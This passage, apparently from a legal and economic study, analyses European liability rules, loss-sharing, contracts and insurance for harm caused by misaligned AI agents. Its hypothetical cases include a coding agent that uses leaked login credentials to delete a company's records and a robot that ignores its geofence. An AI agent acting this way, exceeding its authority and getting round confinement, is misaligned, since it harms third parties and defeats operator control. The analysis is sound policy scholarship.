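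A victim's own carelessness usually reduces the compensation. If a judge held the wholesaler 20% responsible because its staff had left the login details on a public page, it would receive €120,000 instead of €150,000. A lack of backups could reduce the award further.

German victims must also limit their losses after the event, under section 254 of the code. If the wholesaler waited two weeks to start restoring its data, it would receive nothing for the extra lost profit. French law imposes no such duty outside contract. In a 2003 case about a bakery whose owner was injured in an accident, the Court of Cassation held that victims need not limit their losses for the benefit of the person liable.

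The passer-by in the robot case was probably not careless, since she had no reason to expect a robot on a forecourt where its operator had forbidden it to go. But if she walked into it while reading a message, its camera footage might prove it. Parliament's draft expressly allows an operator to use the system's data as evidence of the victim's carelessness, subject to data protection law.

Compliance with the law is a complete defence in product liability only if a legal requirement caused the defect. If a regulation obliged robots to clear a blocked pavement within five seconds, and one hit somebody while doing so, the manufacturer could rely on Article 11(1)(d). The defence does not apply merely because the law permitted the design or an authority had approved it. No law requires agents to ignore boundaries or use a stranger's login details, so this defence should rarely matter in misalignment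 cases.

### The defences in the server and robot cases

| Regime | Defence | Server case | Robot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | No reasonable operator would have guarded against the harm | Probably fails, because the firm left an agent with open internet access unattended. Could succeed if the agent escaped from proper confinement | Fails if the company left an available geofence off. Could succeed if the agent got round a working one |
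| Fault | The harm is too remote | Fails, except perhaps for unusual lost profits in the Netherlands | Fails |
| French liability for things | Force majeure | Fails if software is a thing, because the agent's act is not external | Fails |
| German liability for vehicles | Force majeure | The regime does not apply | Fails, if strict liability covers such a slow vehicle at all |
| Product liability | Development risk | Not needed under the directive, which gives companies no claim. Would probably fail if France allowed the claim | Fails, because the danger was already public |
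| Product liability | Compliance with a legal requirement | Not needed | Fails |
| Parliament's 2020 draft | The agent acted autonomously | Barred | Barred |
| Parliament's 2020 draft | The operator was diligent | Available if the system is unlisted, but hard to prove after an unattended weekend | Barred if the robot is listed. Otherwise possible with a working geofence and proper monitoring |
| All of these regimes | The victim was careless | Reduces any award, because of the published login details | Probably no reduction |

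## Dividing the loss between model provider, agent builder and deployer

If no defence succeeds in the server case, the model provider, the agent builder or the software firm that deployed the agent must pay the wholesaler. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this spread of responsibility is one reason why it remains unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI. Another is that harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, especially while companies keep some of their risk management private.

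### What each firm controls

| Firm | What it controls | What could make it liable |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, hosting, updates, suspension of customers | Fault; product liability for a defective component; the 2020 draft, unless product liability already covers it |
| Agent builder | Tools, standing instructions, default permissions, approval prompts, logging | Fault; product liability for the finished agent; the 2020 draft, with the same exception |
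| Deployer | The task, access to files and the internet, supervision | Fault; national strict liability where software fits; the 2020 draft |

The loss probably would not have happened without all three contributions. The model tended to use a stranger's login details, the tools let it run a delete command, and the deployer did not restrict its internet access.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that records which firm holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the logs, so that the firm controlling the layer that failed can be held liable. This would work for a malfunction in one layer, but not for the server case, where every layer ran as designed and the harm came from the combination. The wholesaler could at least use the register to find out whom to sue.

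*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for acts outside the agent's authorised scope, a platform for careless authentication, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a warning. Under this scheme, most of the wholesaler's loss would fall on the agent builder and very little on the software firm, which seems too lenient because the firm left the agent unsupervised for a weekend.

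The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive exposes the agent builder to more liability than the model provider. As manufacturer of the finished agent, the builder is liable for a defective model as well as for its own work. The provider is liable only if its model made the agent defective. Even then, Article 11(1)(f) exempts the provider if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the builder's instructions. A provider could argue that its model was safe when used with proper permission checks, which the builder left out.

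The builder also cannot prevent every change to the model. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* lets customers build its models into their own applications and lets OpenAI update its services periodically. A builder that consents to such updates probably keeps them within its control, as the directive defines it, and is therefore liable for a defect they introduce.

### Joint liability and recourse

When several firms are jointly and severally liable, the victim can claim the whole loss from any of them, and the firm that pays can seek contribution from the others. Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share. The continental codes mostly impose joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause the same damage, for example in section 840 of the German code and article 2055 of the Italian code. But the wholesaler still has to establish a ground of liability against the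 firm it sues.

When the 2024 directive makes two or more businesses liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The wholesaler cannot rely on this rule, because companies have no claim under the directive. But a family whose photographs the agent deleted from the same server could demand the full cost of restoring them from either the builder or the provider, if both are liable. Article 14 then lets the firm that paid pursue the other, but national law determines the shares. German judges start from equal shares and adjust them to each firm's contribution to the damage.

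Article 12(2) makes an exception for small software makers. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no recourse against that company if their contract waives recourse and the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, counting the companies it is linked to. A start-up that sells a memory tool for agents could therefore ask its customers to waive recourse, and would stay protected if it later grew.

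The exception has little effect for the typical AI agent, because the component maker is often one of the largest companies in the industry and the builder is often small. Larger firms can probably also agree by contract on who finally bears the loss, since Article 15 forbids contractual limits on liability only towards the victim. A lawyer could argue that the express rule for small firms implies that other firms may not waive recourse, but the text does not require that reading.

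The European Parliament's 2020 draft goes further. Article 12 divides the loss among jointly liable operators according to the degree of control each had over the risk. An operator can seek recourse from the others only after the victim has received full compensation. If one operator cannot pay, the others bear its share.

### An example with a bankrupt builder

Suppose the wholesaler sues the software firm and wins €120,000, after a 20% reduction for the published login details. All three firms count as operators under the draft, and the court puts the provider's control at 50%, the builder's at 20% and the deployer's at 30%. The software firm pays the €120,000 and can then recover €60,000 from the provider and €24,000 from the builder.

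If the builder is bankrupt, the other two have to cover its €24,000 share. The draft does not specify how they divide it. If they divided it in proportion to their control, the provider would bear another €15,000 and the deployer another €9,000.

| Situation | Wholesaler receives | Provider bears | Builder bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, all solvent | €120,000 | €60,000 | €24,000 | €36,000 |
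| Joint liability, builder bankrupt | €120,000 | €75,000 | €0 | €45,000 |
| Proportionate liability, builder bankrupt | €96,000 | €60,000 | €0 | €36,000 |
| Deployer alone liable, no recourse | €120,000 | €0 | €0 | €120,000 |

The outcome in the last row could easily happen under Parliament's draft, because the draft leaves backend operators that are also producers to product liability law. The rule that divides the loss by degree of control might then not apply to the provider and the builder. Article 12(3) gives the software firm redress against a producer, but only under the rules on defective products, which do not cover harm to a company's order records.

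The percentages are also largely guesswork, since control over training and control over access have no common unit of comparison. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an American experiment, mock jurors shifted blame from the AI system to its user, which suggests how such judgments might go wrong. Because this shift could reduce what victims receive, the study recommends joint and several liability when careless deployers and users of generative AI together cause an indivisible harm. In Europe, joint liability would usually protect the wholesaler from this bias. But if judges share this bias, they will assign too much of the loss to the deployer when it is divided among the firms.

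### One defendant or several

Bertolini, who would prefer all claims to go to a single party, accepts joint liability in the textbook case where two hunters fire at the same moment and one of them hits a third person, but nobody can tell whose bullet it was. Both hunters did the same dangerous thing, and one of them certainly caused the injury. He thinks accidents with AI are more often like a death in the forest that could have been caused by a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch, so the hunters may not be liable at all.

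His objection is weaker in the server case. It is clear from the logs that the agent deleted the records, and all three firms contributed to that agent. How much each contribution mattered is uncertain, but that affects only recourse among the firms. The objection would be stronger if a disk failure at the wholesaler's own premises might have destroyed the records.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a narrower solution in 2019. Firms that cooperate in supplying parts of one "commercial and technological unit" should be jointly liable if the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which one. Judges would consider whether the firms marketed their parts together and how far the parts depend on each other. A model and the scaffolding built around it would probably count as one unit, but the software firm probably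 would not be part of it, because it only used the finished agent.

Joint liability can be expensive for a victim who does not know which firm was responsible. As Bertolini points out, a claimant who sues only one operator may pick the wrong one, and so has to sue them all. In Germany, where the loser pays the winner's legal costs within a statutory scale, the wholesaler would owe costs to every firm found not liable. If victims could claim from one designated firm, the wholesaler would need only one lawsuit and perhaps no expert on how the model works.

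Bertolini expects this to make most litigation unnecessary. The liable firm could insure itself and pass the premium on in its prices. It could also combine many judgments about the same defect into one claim against the manufacturer, or negotiate with the manufacturer as part of their business relationship. Combining claims or negotiating is realistic for a large deployer with thousands of robots, but a software firm with one accident has no other claims to combine and little bargaining power.

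If all claims had to go to that firm, it would have to find €120,000 at once and then pursue a much larger company that holds most of the evidence. Many such claims would not be worth bringing, so the dispute would end only because the small firm bore the loss. Joint liability at least lets the wholesaler sue the provider first, and the provider then has to pursue the software firm for its €36,000 share. Parliament's draft would also require producers to give operators and victims information that helps identify who is liable.

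Letting the victim claim against only one firm also gives no protection if that firm is bankrupt and uninsured. Bertolini allows for adding joint liability to protect victims further. A workable compromise would be to make the deployer liable first, and the provider and builder liable for whatever it cannot pay. The wholesaler would usually need only one lawsuit, and would go uncompensated only if none of the three firms could pay.

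### How contracts move the loss

Recourse depends heavily on the contracts between the firms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* excludes each party's liability to the other for lost profits and lost data, and caps liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits also apply to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Suppose the builder is solvent after all and pays the wholesaler €120,000. If it had bought €20,000 of model access in those 12 months, it could recover at most €20,000 of the provider's €60,000 share, and perhaps nothing if an arbitrator treats the payment as an indirect loss.

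An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party, and the standard ones offer little help when a misaligned agent causes harm. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that their paid use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property rights. OpenAI's *Service terms* contain a similar promise about output for customers who build on its models. Neither promise covers a claim by a third party whose records an agent deleted.

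In the other direction, Anthropic's customers must indemnify the company against third-party claims related to their inputs or to any use that breaks its rules, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. The employee's request to repair the data import was an input, so if the wholesaler sued the provider first, a provider with such terms could try to make its customer repay everything. The customer would reply that the claim concerned the model's behaviour, not the request, and would also rely on an exception for claims that arise from the indemnified party's own violation of the law.

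Businesses can settle most of this division by contract. German courts strike out unreasonable liability limits in standard terms, even between companies. However, Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish subsidiary under Irish law, which is more tolerant of such limits, and must arbitrate disputes in Dublin. If only the builder signed these terms, the liability cap does not bind the software firm, but the firm would need its own ground for recourse against the provider. A large deployer may be able to negotiate better terms.

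None of these clauses reduces what the wholesaler can claim, because a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who did not sign it. Article 15 of the 2024 directive confirms this for product liability and also covers victims who did sign, such as a consumer who bought the agent. Article 2(2) of Parliament's draft voids any agreement with a victim that limits the victim's rights, even one made after the accident. Read literally, the provision could prevent ordinary settlements, which Parliament presumably did not intend.

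A firm can shift the risk to its own customers, as JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, does in its *Digital Services Agreement*, last updated on 18 March 2026. Customers who let an agent use their login details are responsible if it misinterprets their instructions, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". They also have to monitor the agent, and the bank may treat its instructions as their own. ActuIA dated the bank's warning about losses to 13 October 2026, but the agreement already contained the rule. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reports that on the 13 October earnings call the bank's chief executive announced that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts.

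This is nearly the opposite of the allocation in *Delegation Rights*, which would make the provider liable for what its agent does outside the agent's authority. A European bank could not simply copy the clause for consumers, because EU law requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Courts would have to decide whether a customer who gives an agent their login details has authorised every payment it makes.

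JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of use* apply the same rule to anyone who causes an agent to interact with the bank's systems. A wholesaler could publish similar terms and then sue the software firm for breach of contract. In Germany, this claim would not be limited to the protected interests listed in section 823(1), but a judge would have to accept that an agent can conclude a contract by visiting a page that nobody at the firm has seen.

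### A provider in another country

Under the Rome II Regulation, which determines the law for claims outside contract, the court normally applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, regardless of where the provider trained its model or where the agent was running. If the wholesaler is in Hamburg and rents a server in Dublin, the firms can dispute whether the damage occurred in Dublin, where the disk is, or in Hamburg, where the business stopped. For defective products, the law of the victim's home country usually applies if the product was marketed there, unless the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that it would be.

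Under Article 20 of the regulation, the law that governed the paying firm's debt to the victim determines whether that firm can recover from the others. If the software firm pays the wholesaler under German law, German law also governs its recourse against an American provider, leaving aside any contract between them.

A German judgment is enforceable throughout the EU without a separate procedure, so a victim can collect more easily if the provider has assets there. European customers of both leading American providers contract with Irish companies, Anthropic Ireland and, according to OpenAI's *Business Terms*, OpenAI Ireland. The Irish subsidiary may not have trained or tested the model, so a fault claim against it may fail. But since it sells an American product to European customers, an injured individual could argue that it is liable as the importer under the 2024 directive. Parliament's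 draft would also require every producer to appoint a liability representative in the Union, but the representative would only answer requests and would not pay the victim.

Enforcing the judgment in the United States is slower. The EU and the US have no treaty in force on enforcing each other's judgments, because by 2025 the US had signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention. Most American states, including California, enforce foreign money judgments if the defendant had a fair hearing and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant. A provider with no European customers could dispute that jurisdiction. China, where developers publish many of the best open models, has enforcement treaties with some EU member states, such as France and Italy, but not with Germany.

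### When nobody knows whose agent it was

An agent that logs in with real credentials looks like a member of the wholesaler's staff. Suppose the records show that two agents from different firms entered the server that weekend and either could have deleted the files. This resembles the textbook case of two hunters who both fire when only one shot hits the victim. Under section 830 of the German Civil Code, both firms are liable if each acted wrongfully and could have caused the whole loss. Article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code leads to a similar result, except that a firm escapes liability if it proves that its agent did not delete the files.

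In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court applied that article to women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy and who could not tell which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer that had put DES on the market could be liable for the whole loss. A victim might try the same argument against all providers whose models share a tendency to break into servers. The DES manufacturers had all sold the same defective drug, but the wholesaler would first have to prove that each provider was at fault or had sold a defective model.

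If the wholesaler knows which model was used but not who deployed it, the provider's account records may identify the deployer. Anthropic treats its customers' inputs and outputs as confidential, but its terms allow disclosure when a law or a court order requires it. A court order is difficult to obtain against a company that may have done nothing wrong.

Labels could make identification easier. JPMorgan Chase requires agents to identify themselves and mark their traffic, and Hong reports that Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol that shows when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Labels help with agents that follow the rules, but an agent using a stranger's password is already breaking them. If it also runs on a model that someone downloaded, no provider has records of it.

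Under the 2024 directive, an individual who knows which product caused the damage but cannot find a responsible firm in the EU can ask the product's distributor to name one. The distributor is liable if it fails to name such a firm, or its own supplier, within a month. If nobody is liable, or those liable cannot pay, Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims of defective products from a fund, preferably one that uses no public money. The preamble to Parliament's draft also encourages special funds, but only for exceptional cases.

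Traffic law has a better model: EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles, usually financed by motor insurers. A similar fund for AI agents could collect contributions from providers and large deployers. It would need to require strict proof that an agent caused the loss, or every company with an unexplained break-in could blame an unknown agent. Motor funds can refuse most claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles, partly to prevent fraud, and a fund with the same limit would not compensate the wholesaler.

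## Which regime makes operators bear the cost of misalignment

A compensation fund helps victims, but if a firm's contribution stays the same whatever its agents do, the fund gives the firm no reason to make them safer. Liability can, because a firm that must pay for the harm its agents cause has to consider the expected loss when it decides how to run them. Economists call this internalising the cost.

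### How liability changes a firm's choices

The standard analysis goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), and a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), gives the algebra. A firm spends x on care. An accident causes harm h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is lowest. Some accidents still happen at that point, because preventing them would cost more than it saves.

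In theory, strict liability and a fault rule both lead the firm to take due care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for every accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and the cheapest choice for the firm is the best one for society. Under a fault rule, the firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court demands. If the court demands exactly the best level of care, the firm will provide it, because spending less would expose it to claims and spending more would gain it nothing.

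Firms use a risky technology more under a fault rule than under strict liability. Under a fault rule, a careful firm pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. Each extra task it gives an agent adds some expected harm that strangers bear, so the firm uses agents too much. Under strict liability, the firm pays for that harm too, so it stops adding tasks when the next one is worth less than its full cost. A court could in principle find a firm negligent for using agents so often, but Shavell points out that judges would find it very hard to determine the right amount of an activity.

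Strict liability also requires less of the judge, who only has to measure the harm. Under a fault rule, the judge has to work out which precautions were worth taking and whether the firm took them. Courts leave precautions they cannot observe out of the standard of care, so firms neglect them. This is a serious drawback with misalignment, because a court will find it difficult to establish years later what a provider rewarded during training or how hard its staff looked for bad behaviour.

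American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the second condition. On his view, widespread office use of AI agents would not be a reason to reject strict liability. European legislatures have long accepted strict liability for cars, even though cars are common.

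In practice, victims do not always win and firms cannot always pay. Let q be the chance that a victim claims and succeeds, and A the most that the firm can end up paying, whether because of a statutory cap or because it owns nothing more. The firm then minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, A)

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Anything that lowers q or A makes accidents cheaper for the firm but not for its victims.

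### An example with €10 million of harm

Suppose a firm runs an agent for a year, and a misaligned act would cause strangers €10 million of harm (an invented figure). The firm can do nothing, monitor the agent, or monitor it and restrict its access to other systems.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost with a €1m cap | Firm's cost with q = 0.6 and no cap |
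|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 2% | €200,000 | €200,000 | €20,000 | €120,000 |
| Monitoring | €50,000 | 1% | €100,000 | €150,000 | €60,000 | €110,000 |
| Monitoring and restricted access | €120,000 | 0.2% | €20,000 | €140,000 | €122,000 | €132,000 |

Society does best when the firm both monitors the agent and restricts its access. A strictly liable firm that always had to pay in full would also do best by taking both precautions. If its liability is capped at €1 million, its cheapest choice is to take neither. If there is no cap but only 60% of claims succeed, it monitors the agent but doesn't restrict its access.

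Restricting access costs the firm another €70,000, which is worthwhile only if it expects to pay at least €8.75 million after an accident. A one-eighth shortfall in liability is therefore enough to make the firm decide against restricting access.

Bertolini reports that claimants won at most about 60% of court cases under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. This figure leaves out everyone who never sued, so 60% is not a pessimistic estimate of how often people who are harmed recover their losses. If an agent costs 100,000 people €5 each, hardly any of them will go to court.

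Now suppose the firm is liable only for fault, and courts require only monitoring, perhaps because most firms do no more. The firm spends €50,000 on monitoring and owes nothing after an accident. It has no reason to spend the further €70,000, although this would reduce expected harm by €80,000. Strangers bear an expected loss of €100,000 a year.

If courts correctly require firms both to monitor and to restrict access, a fault rule can work better than strict liability. Suppose 80% of claims succeed. A strictly liable firm would only monitor, because that costs it €130,000 and doing both would cost €136,000. Under the fault rule, a firm that does both isn't liable, so doing both costs it only €120,000 and it would restrict access too. However, victims who have to prove fault usually succeed less often than those who don't, so using the same 80% for both rules overstates the fault rule's advantage.

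Courts are also likely to be unpredictable while the standard of care for firms using agents is unsettled. Shavell shows that firms then tend to take more care than is worthwhile, because a safety margin protects them against a judge's mistake.

In the example, the liability rule also affects how much firms use agents. Suppose the agent is worth €130,000 a year to the firm. Even with both precautions, it costs society €140,000, so nobody should run it. A strictly liable firm would give it up. A careful firm under a fault rule would pay only the €120,000 for precautions and keep running it.

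Higher awards could offset a low success rate. If only 60% of claims succeed, damages of about €16.7 million would restore the firm's expected payout to the right level. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends broader punitive damages in American law for uninsurable catastrophic risks. French and German courts generally compensate victims only for their loss, so this remedy would need legislation there.

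### Caps and firms that cannot pay

The European Parliament's 2020 draft combined strict liability with low ceilings on compensation. For a listed high-risk system, Article 5 limits compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm. If the combined claims of several victims of the same operation exceed the ceiling, each victim receives proportionately less.

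If a listed agent destroyed property belonging to 20 firms in one run and each lost €500,000, their losses would total €10 million. The operator would owe only €1 million, so each firm would receive €50,000. With the figures in the table, an operator that knew this in advance would save money by taking no precautions.

According to the preamble, the ceiling can be low because the draft deals with harm to a single person from a single operation, whereas product liability deals with whole product lines. This reasoning does not fit Article 5(2), which applies the same ceiling to several victims combined. The draft also does not define "operation". If 1,000 copies of an agent fail after the same update, a court could treat the failures as one operation, with a €1 million ceiling for property damage, or as 1,000 operations, with ceilings totalling €1 billion.

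The ceilings also favour operators of the more dangerous systems. Article 9 leaves compensation for unlisted systems to national law, which often sets no maximum. A careless operator of an unlisted agent might therefore owe the full €10 million, while a careless operator of a listed agent might owe a tenth of that. The operator of the listed agent would owe the rest only if victims could also bring an ordinary fault claim, which the draft does not clearly allow.

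The caps do not affect the wholesaler, the passer-by or the appliance seller's competitor, whose losses fall below them. Caps are also defensible because insurers can more easily price a risk with a known maximum. A cap near the largest realistic loss only slightly weakens an operator's incentive to prevent harm, but a cap at a tenth of that loss removes most of it.

A firm with €1 million in assets has the same incentives as one whose liability is capped at €1 million, because a larger accident would bankrupt it and leave the victims to bear the rest of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A corporate group can create it deliberately by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

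One remedy Shavell discusses, a minimum asset requirement, would keep out small firms whose work is worth more than the harm it causes. Another, a yearly charge equal to the expected harm, would be easier for them to afford. In the example, a firm with €1 million could pay €200,000 for an unmonitored agent or €20,000 for a well-restricted one, and would choose the restricted one. But the authority that sets the charge has to know the probabilities of harm, and nobody knows them for misalignment.

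Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues more generally that if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, the people behind it may be unable to pay for the results, in which case tort law will neither deter them nor compensate the victims. He therefore puts safety regulation first. A rule restricting what certain kinds of agents can access would bind a poor firm as much as a rich one. But the regulator still has to know which precautions are worth requiring, and judges face the same difficulty under a fault rule.

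### What is special about misalignment

Misalignment is harder for the liability model to handle than ordinary accidents are. Weil and colleagues expect failures caused by a lack of ability to become rarer and milder as AI improves. But harm from misaligned systems may grow, because a more capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage, and capabilities have so far improved faster than alignment. A liability regime that works for accidents in 2026 may therefore be too weak a few years later.

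The provider is also in the best position to reduce the risk. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model, and restricting access would cost each of them €70,000, or €70 million in total. If the provider could reduce the risk by the same amount through better training for €20 million, it should do so. But if only the deployers are liable, the provider benefits from that spending only when customers pay more for a safer model, and most customers can't tell which model is safer. In Shavell's analysis of consumer products, a manufacturer that isn't liable takes no care when buyers cannot observe how safe its product is.

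Copies also fail together. Suppose the same 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of a €10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, there will be about ten a year and rarely more than twenty, so an insurer can collect €100 million in annual premiums and be fairly sure that claims will come to roughly that much. If the accidents all come from one tendency that appears everywhere at once, there may be none for 99 years and then 1,000 in a single year, costing €10 billion. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but no insurer could treat the two risks alike.

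The worst accidents could cause damages greater than any firm's assets. Weil and colleagues mention damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance if an AI system in charge of critical infrastructure failed. A developer worth €50 billion would lose everything in a €50 billion accident and could lose no more in a €500 billion one. Liability therefore gives it no incentive to prevent the additional €450 billion in damage.

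Courts can further weaken incentives if they excuse harm because it was very unusual. Shavell objects that such a rule gives firms less reason to find out what could go wrong. This objection is especially strong for misalignment, because much of what a provider can do about unwanted tendencies is to find them before release.

### Provider or deployer

Both the provider and the deployer can take precautions, but dividing the loss between them weakens each one's incentive to do so. Suppose the deployer bears half of every loss. Restricting access still costs it €70,000 but now saves it only €40,000, so it leaves the access open. The provider reasons the same way about its precautions in training.

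Shavell finds that a fault rule can avoid this problem. If the other party was careful, a careless firm must pay for the whole loss, not just a share. Under strict liability, the parties would have to coordinate, for example through a contract that assigns each precaution to whoever can take it more cheaply. But most customers simply accept the provider's standard terms.

Some economists would therefore combine the two rules. *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) discusses what it calls design limitations, where a robot behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. Its example is a self-driving car that cannot detect that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. Ordinary product liability does not make the manufacturer pay for failing to anticipate every such case, yet the manufacturer could make such cases rarer through research and safety updates.

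In a companion paper, the same economists propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which operators and victims bear the losses caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though everyone was careful. In the server case, the software firm would pay, since it left the agent unattended with open internet access. If it had confined the agent properly, the manufacturer would pay. In the robot case, the passer-by could claim from the manufacturer without proving a defect, even if the geofence was working.

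This is the most attractive option for misalignment because it gives the provider a reason to look for tendencies that no court would have blamed it for missing. But someone has to establish in every case whether the deployer was careful, and a victim who misjudges this will sue the wrong firm. A legislature would also have to decide whether the agent builder or the model provider is liable, since both may count as manufacturers.

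Making the provider pay for everything would be simpler, but deployers would become less careful unless the provider charged reckless customers more. A provider that hosts its model can watch how customers use it and suspend the most reckless ones. A provider that has published its model's weights can't do either, and the deployer is the only realistic defendant for agents built on such models.

Placing all liability on the deployer has a precedent in aviation. Guerra and colleagues report that in the United States airlines, not manufacturers, have generally been liable for accidents caused by autopilots. Manufacturers protected themselves with disclaimers and warnings and fought the remaining claims. Airlines are large customers with their own engineers, so they can insist on a safer autopilot. A software firm with a dozen employees has no such influence over the company that trained the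 model it deploys.

The table below applies the model to the main regimes. Its last column shows whether a careful firm still has a reason to use agents less.

| Regime | Who bears the cost | What remains with victims | Does it discourage overuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | A careless deployer, builder or provider | All harm despite due care, and in Germany most purely financial loss | No |
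| French liability for things | The custodian, usually the deployer | Little, if software is a thing | Yes |
| German liability for vehicles | The keeper | Purely financial loss, and anything above the statutory maximum | Yes, where the act applies |
| 2024 Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and the model provider if its component was defective | Lost business data, purely financial loss, and harm without a defect | Partly |
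| Parliament's 2020 draft, listed systems | The operators, except most model providers | Everything above €1m or €2m | Only up to the cap |
| Parliament's 2020 draft, unlisted systems | An operator that cannot prove diligence | Harm despite diligence | No |
| Bertolini's 2025 proposal | One operator, or provider and deployer each for its own activity | Harm from systems that are not high-risk | Yes, for high-risk systems |

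For delivery robots, French law comes closest to the rule that works best in the model, because the courier company pays however careful it was. For agents that only handle data, no regime in force comes nearly as close. The directive can make the model provider liable, but not for the wholesaler's loss. A provider deciding how much to spend on preventing break-ins can therefore ignore the value of European companies' records, unless national law makes it liable for such losses.

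### Insurance

Insurance replaces a rare, large bill with a regular premium, and whether the insured firm stays careful depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. Suppose the law requires the same firm, with €1 million in assets, to insure for €10 million. Before adding its own costs, an insurer that checks precautions would charge €200,000 for an unmonitored agent and €20,000 for one with restricted access, so the firm would restrict access. If the insurer can't tell the difference, it charges everyone the same, and the firm saves €120,000 by not restricting access. Shavell therefore supports compulsory insurance mainly where insurers can observe care, and warns that it may otherwise make matters worse.

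Without an obligation to insure, such a firm would have little reason to buy full cover, because most of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

Agents are in some ways easier to check than drivers, because their permissions and actions are recorded. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a start-up that plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk. A firm that pays when its own monitoring fails has a good reason to monitor well, but it will learn much less about how the underlying model was trained.

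Parliament's draft requires the frontend operator of a listed system to insure it, and the backend operator to hold business or product liability insurance. The cover only has to match the compensation set in the draft, so the low ceilings also limit the required insurance. Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in cover, but it also feared that an unguided market would offer uniform policies at excessive prices and lead operators to pick the cheapest. The preamble suggests exploring insurance linked to the product instead of the person. One policy for each model version would suit agents whose copies share the same tendencies, but its price would not reflect how careful each deployer is.

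In the United States, insurers are withdrawing from the risk more than they are taking it on. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described an industry preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found such exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered.

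Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, so she has a commercial interest in this gap, but the other reports are consistent with her claim.

It is also uncertain whether older policies that do not mention AI cover losses caused by agents. Rosanes (2026) notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that these policies were not designed for agents and that disputes may already be forming. Lyons (2026) expects in *Arising Out of AI?* that the new exclusions will cause disputes too. For example, if an employee approves a message that an agent drafted, it is debatable whether the resulting loss arises out of AI. Cyber insurers spent years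 defining what counts as a hack, and agents are now raising new questions about it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The coding agent that entered the wholesaler's server, for example, had no permission to be there but was not sent by a criminal.

If an insurance policy excludes a harm, the firm is still liable but has to pay from its own assets, which may be very little for a small deployer. Losing cover also doesn't make a firm more careful if it hasn't noticed the loss. European motor insurance avoids part of this problem because insurers generally have to pay injured third parties first, even when an exclusion applies. Compulsory insurance for AI agents would need the same rule.

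### The nuclear model

Nuclear law deals with accidents that are rare, cause enormous losses and involve many suppliers. Under the Paris Convention, which applies in much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable and nobody else is liable, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. A victim cannot sue the firm that designed a faulty reactor, and the operator can recover from that firm only if their contract expressly says so. Otherwise, the operator can recover only from an individual who intended the damage.

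Since 2022, the convention has required states to set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million per accident in ordinary cases, and the operator must hold insurance or other security. A supplementary convention adds public money, up to a total of €1.5 billion. Germany makes its operators liable without limit, with security of up to €2.5 billion.

Channelling liability to nuclear operators began in the 1950s, largely because American suppliers would not deliver reactors to Europe if liability for one accident could ruin them. It also means that dozens of suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster. Bertolini's proposal for a single liable operator would have the same advantage.

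The comparison with AI agents is limited because nuclear operators are few and licensed, and inspectors examine a reactor's design before anyone switches it on. Relieving the designer of liability is less dangerous when a regulator has already checked the design. No authority approves AI models in this way. If the law channelled all liability to deployers, the model's developer would have the least reason to reduce misalignment, even though it has the most influence over it.

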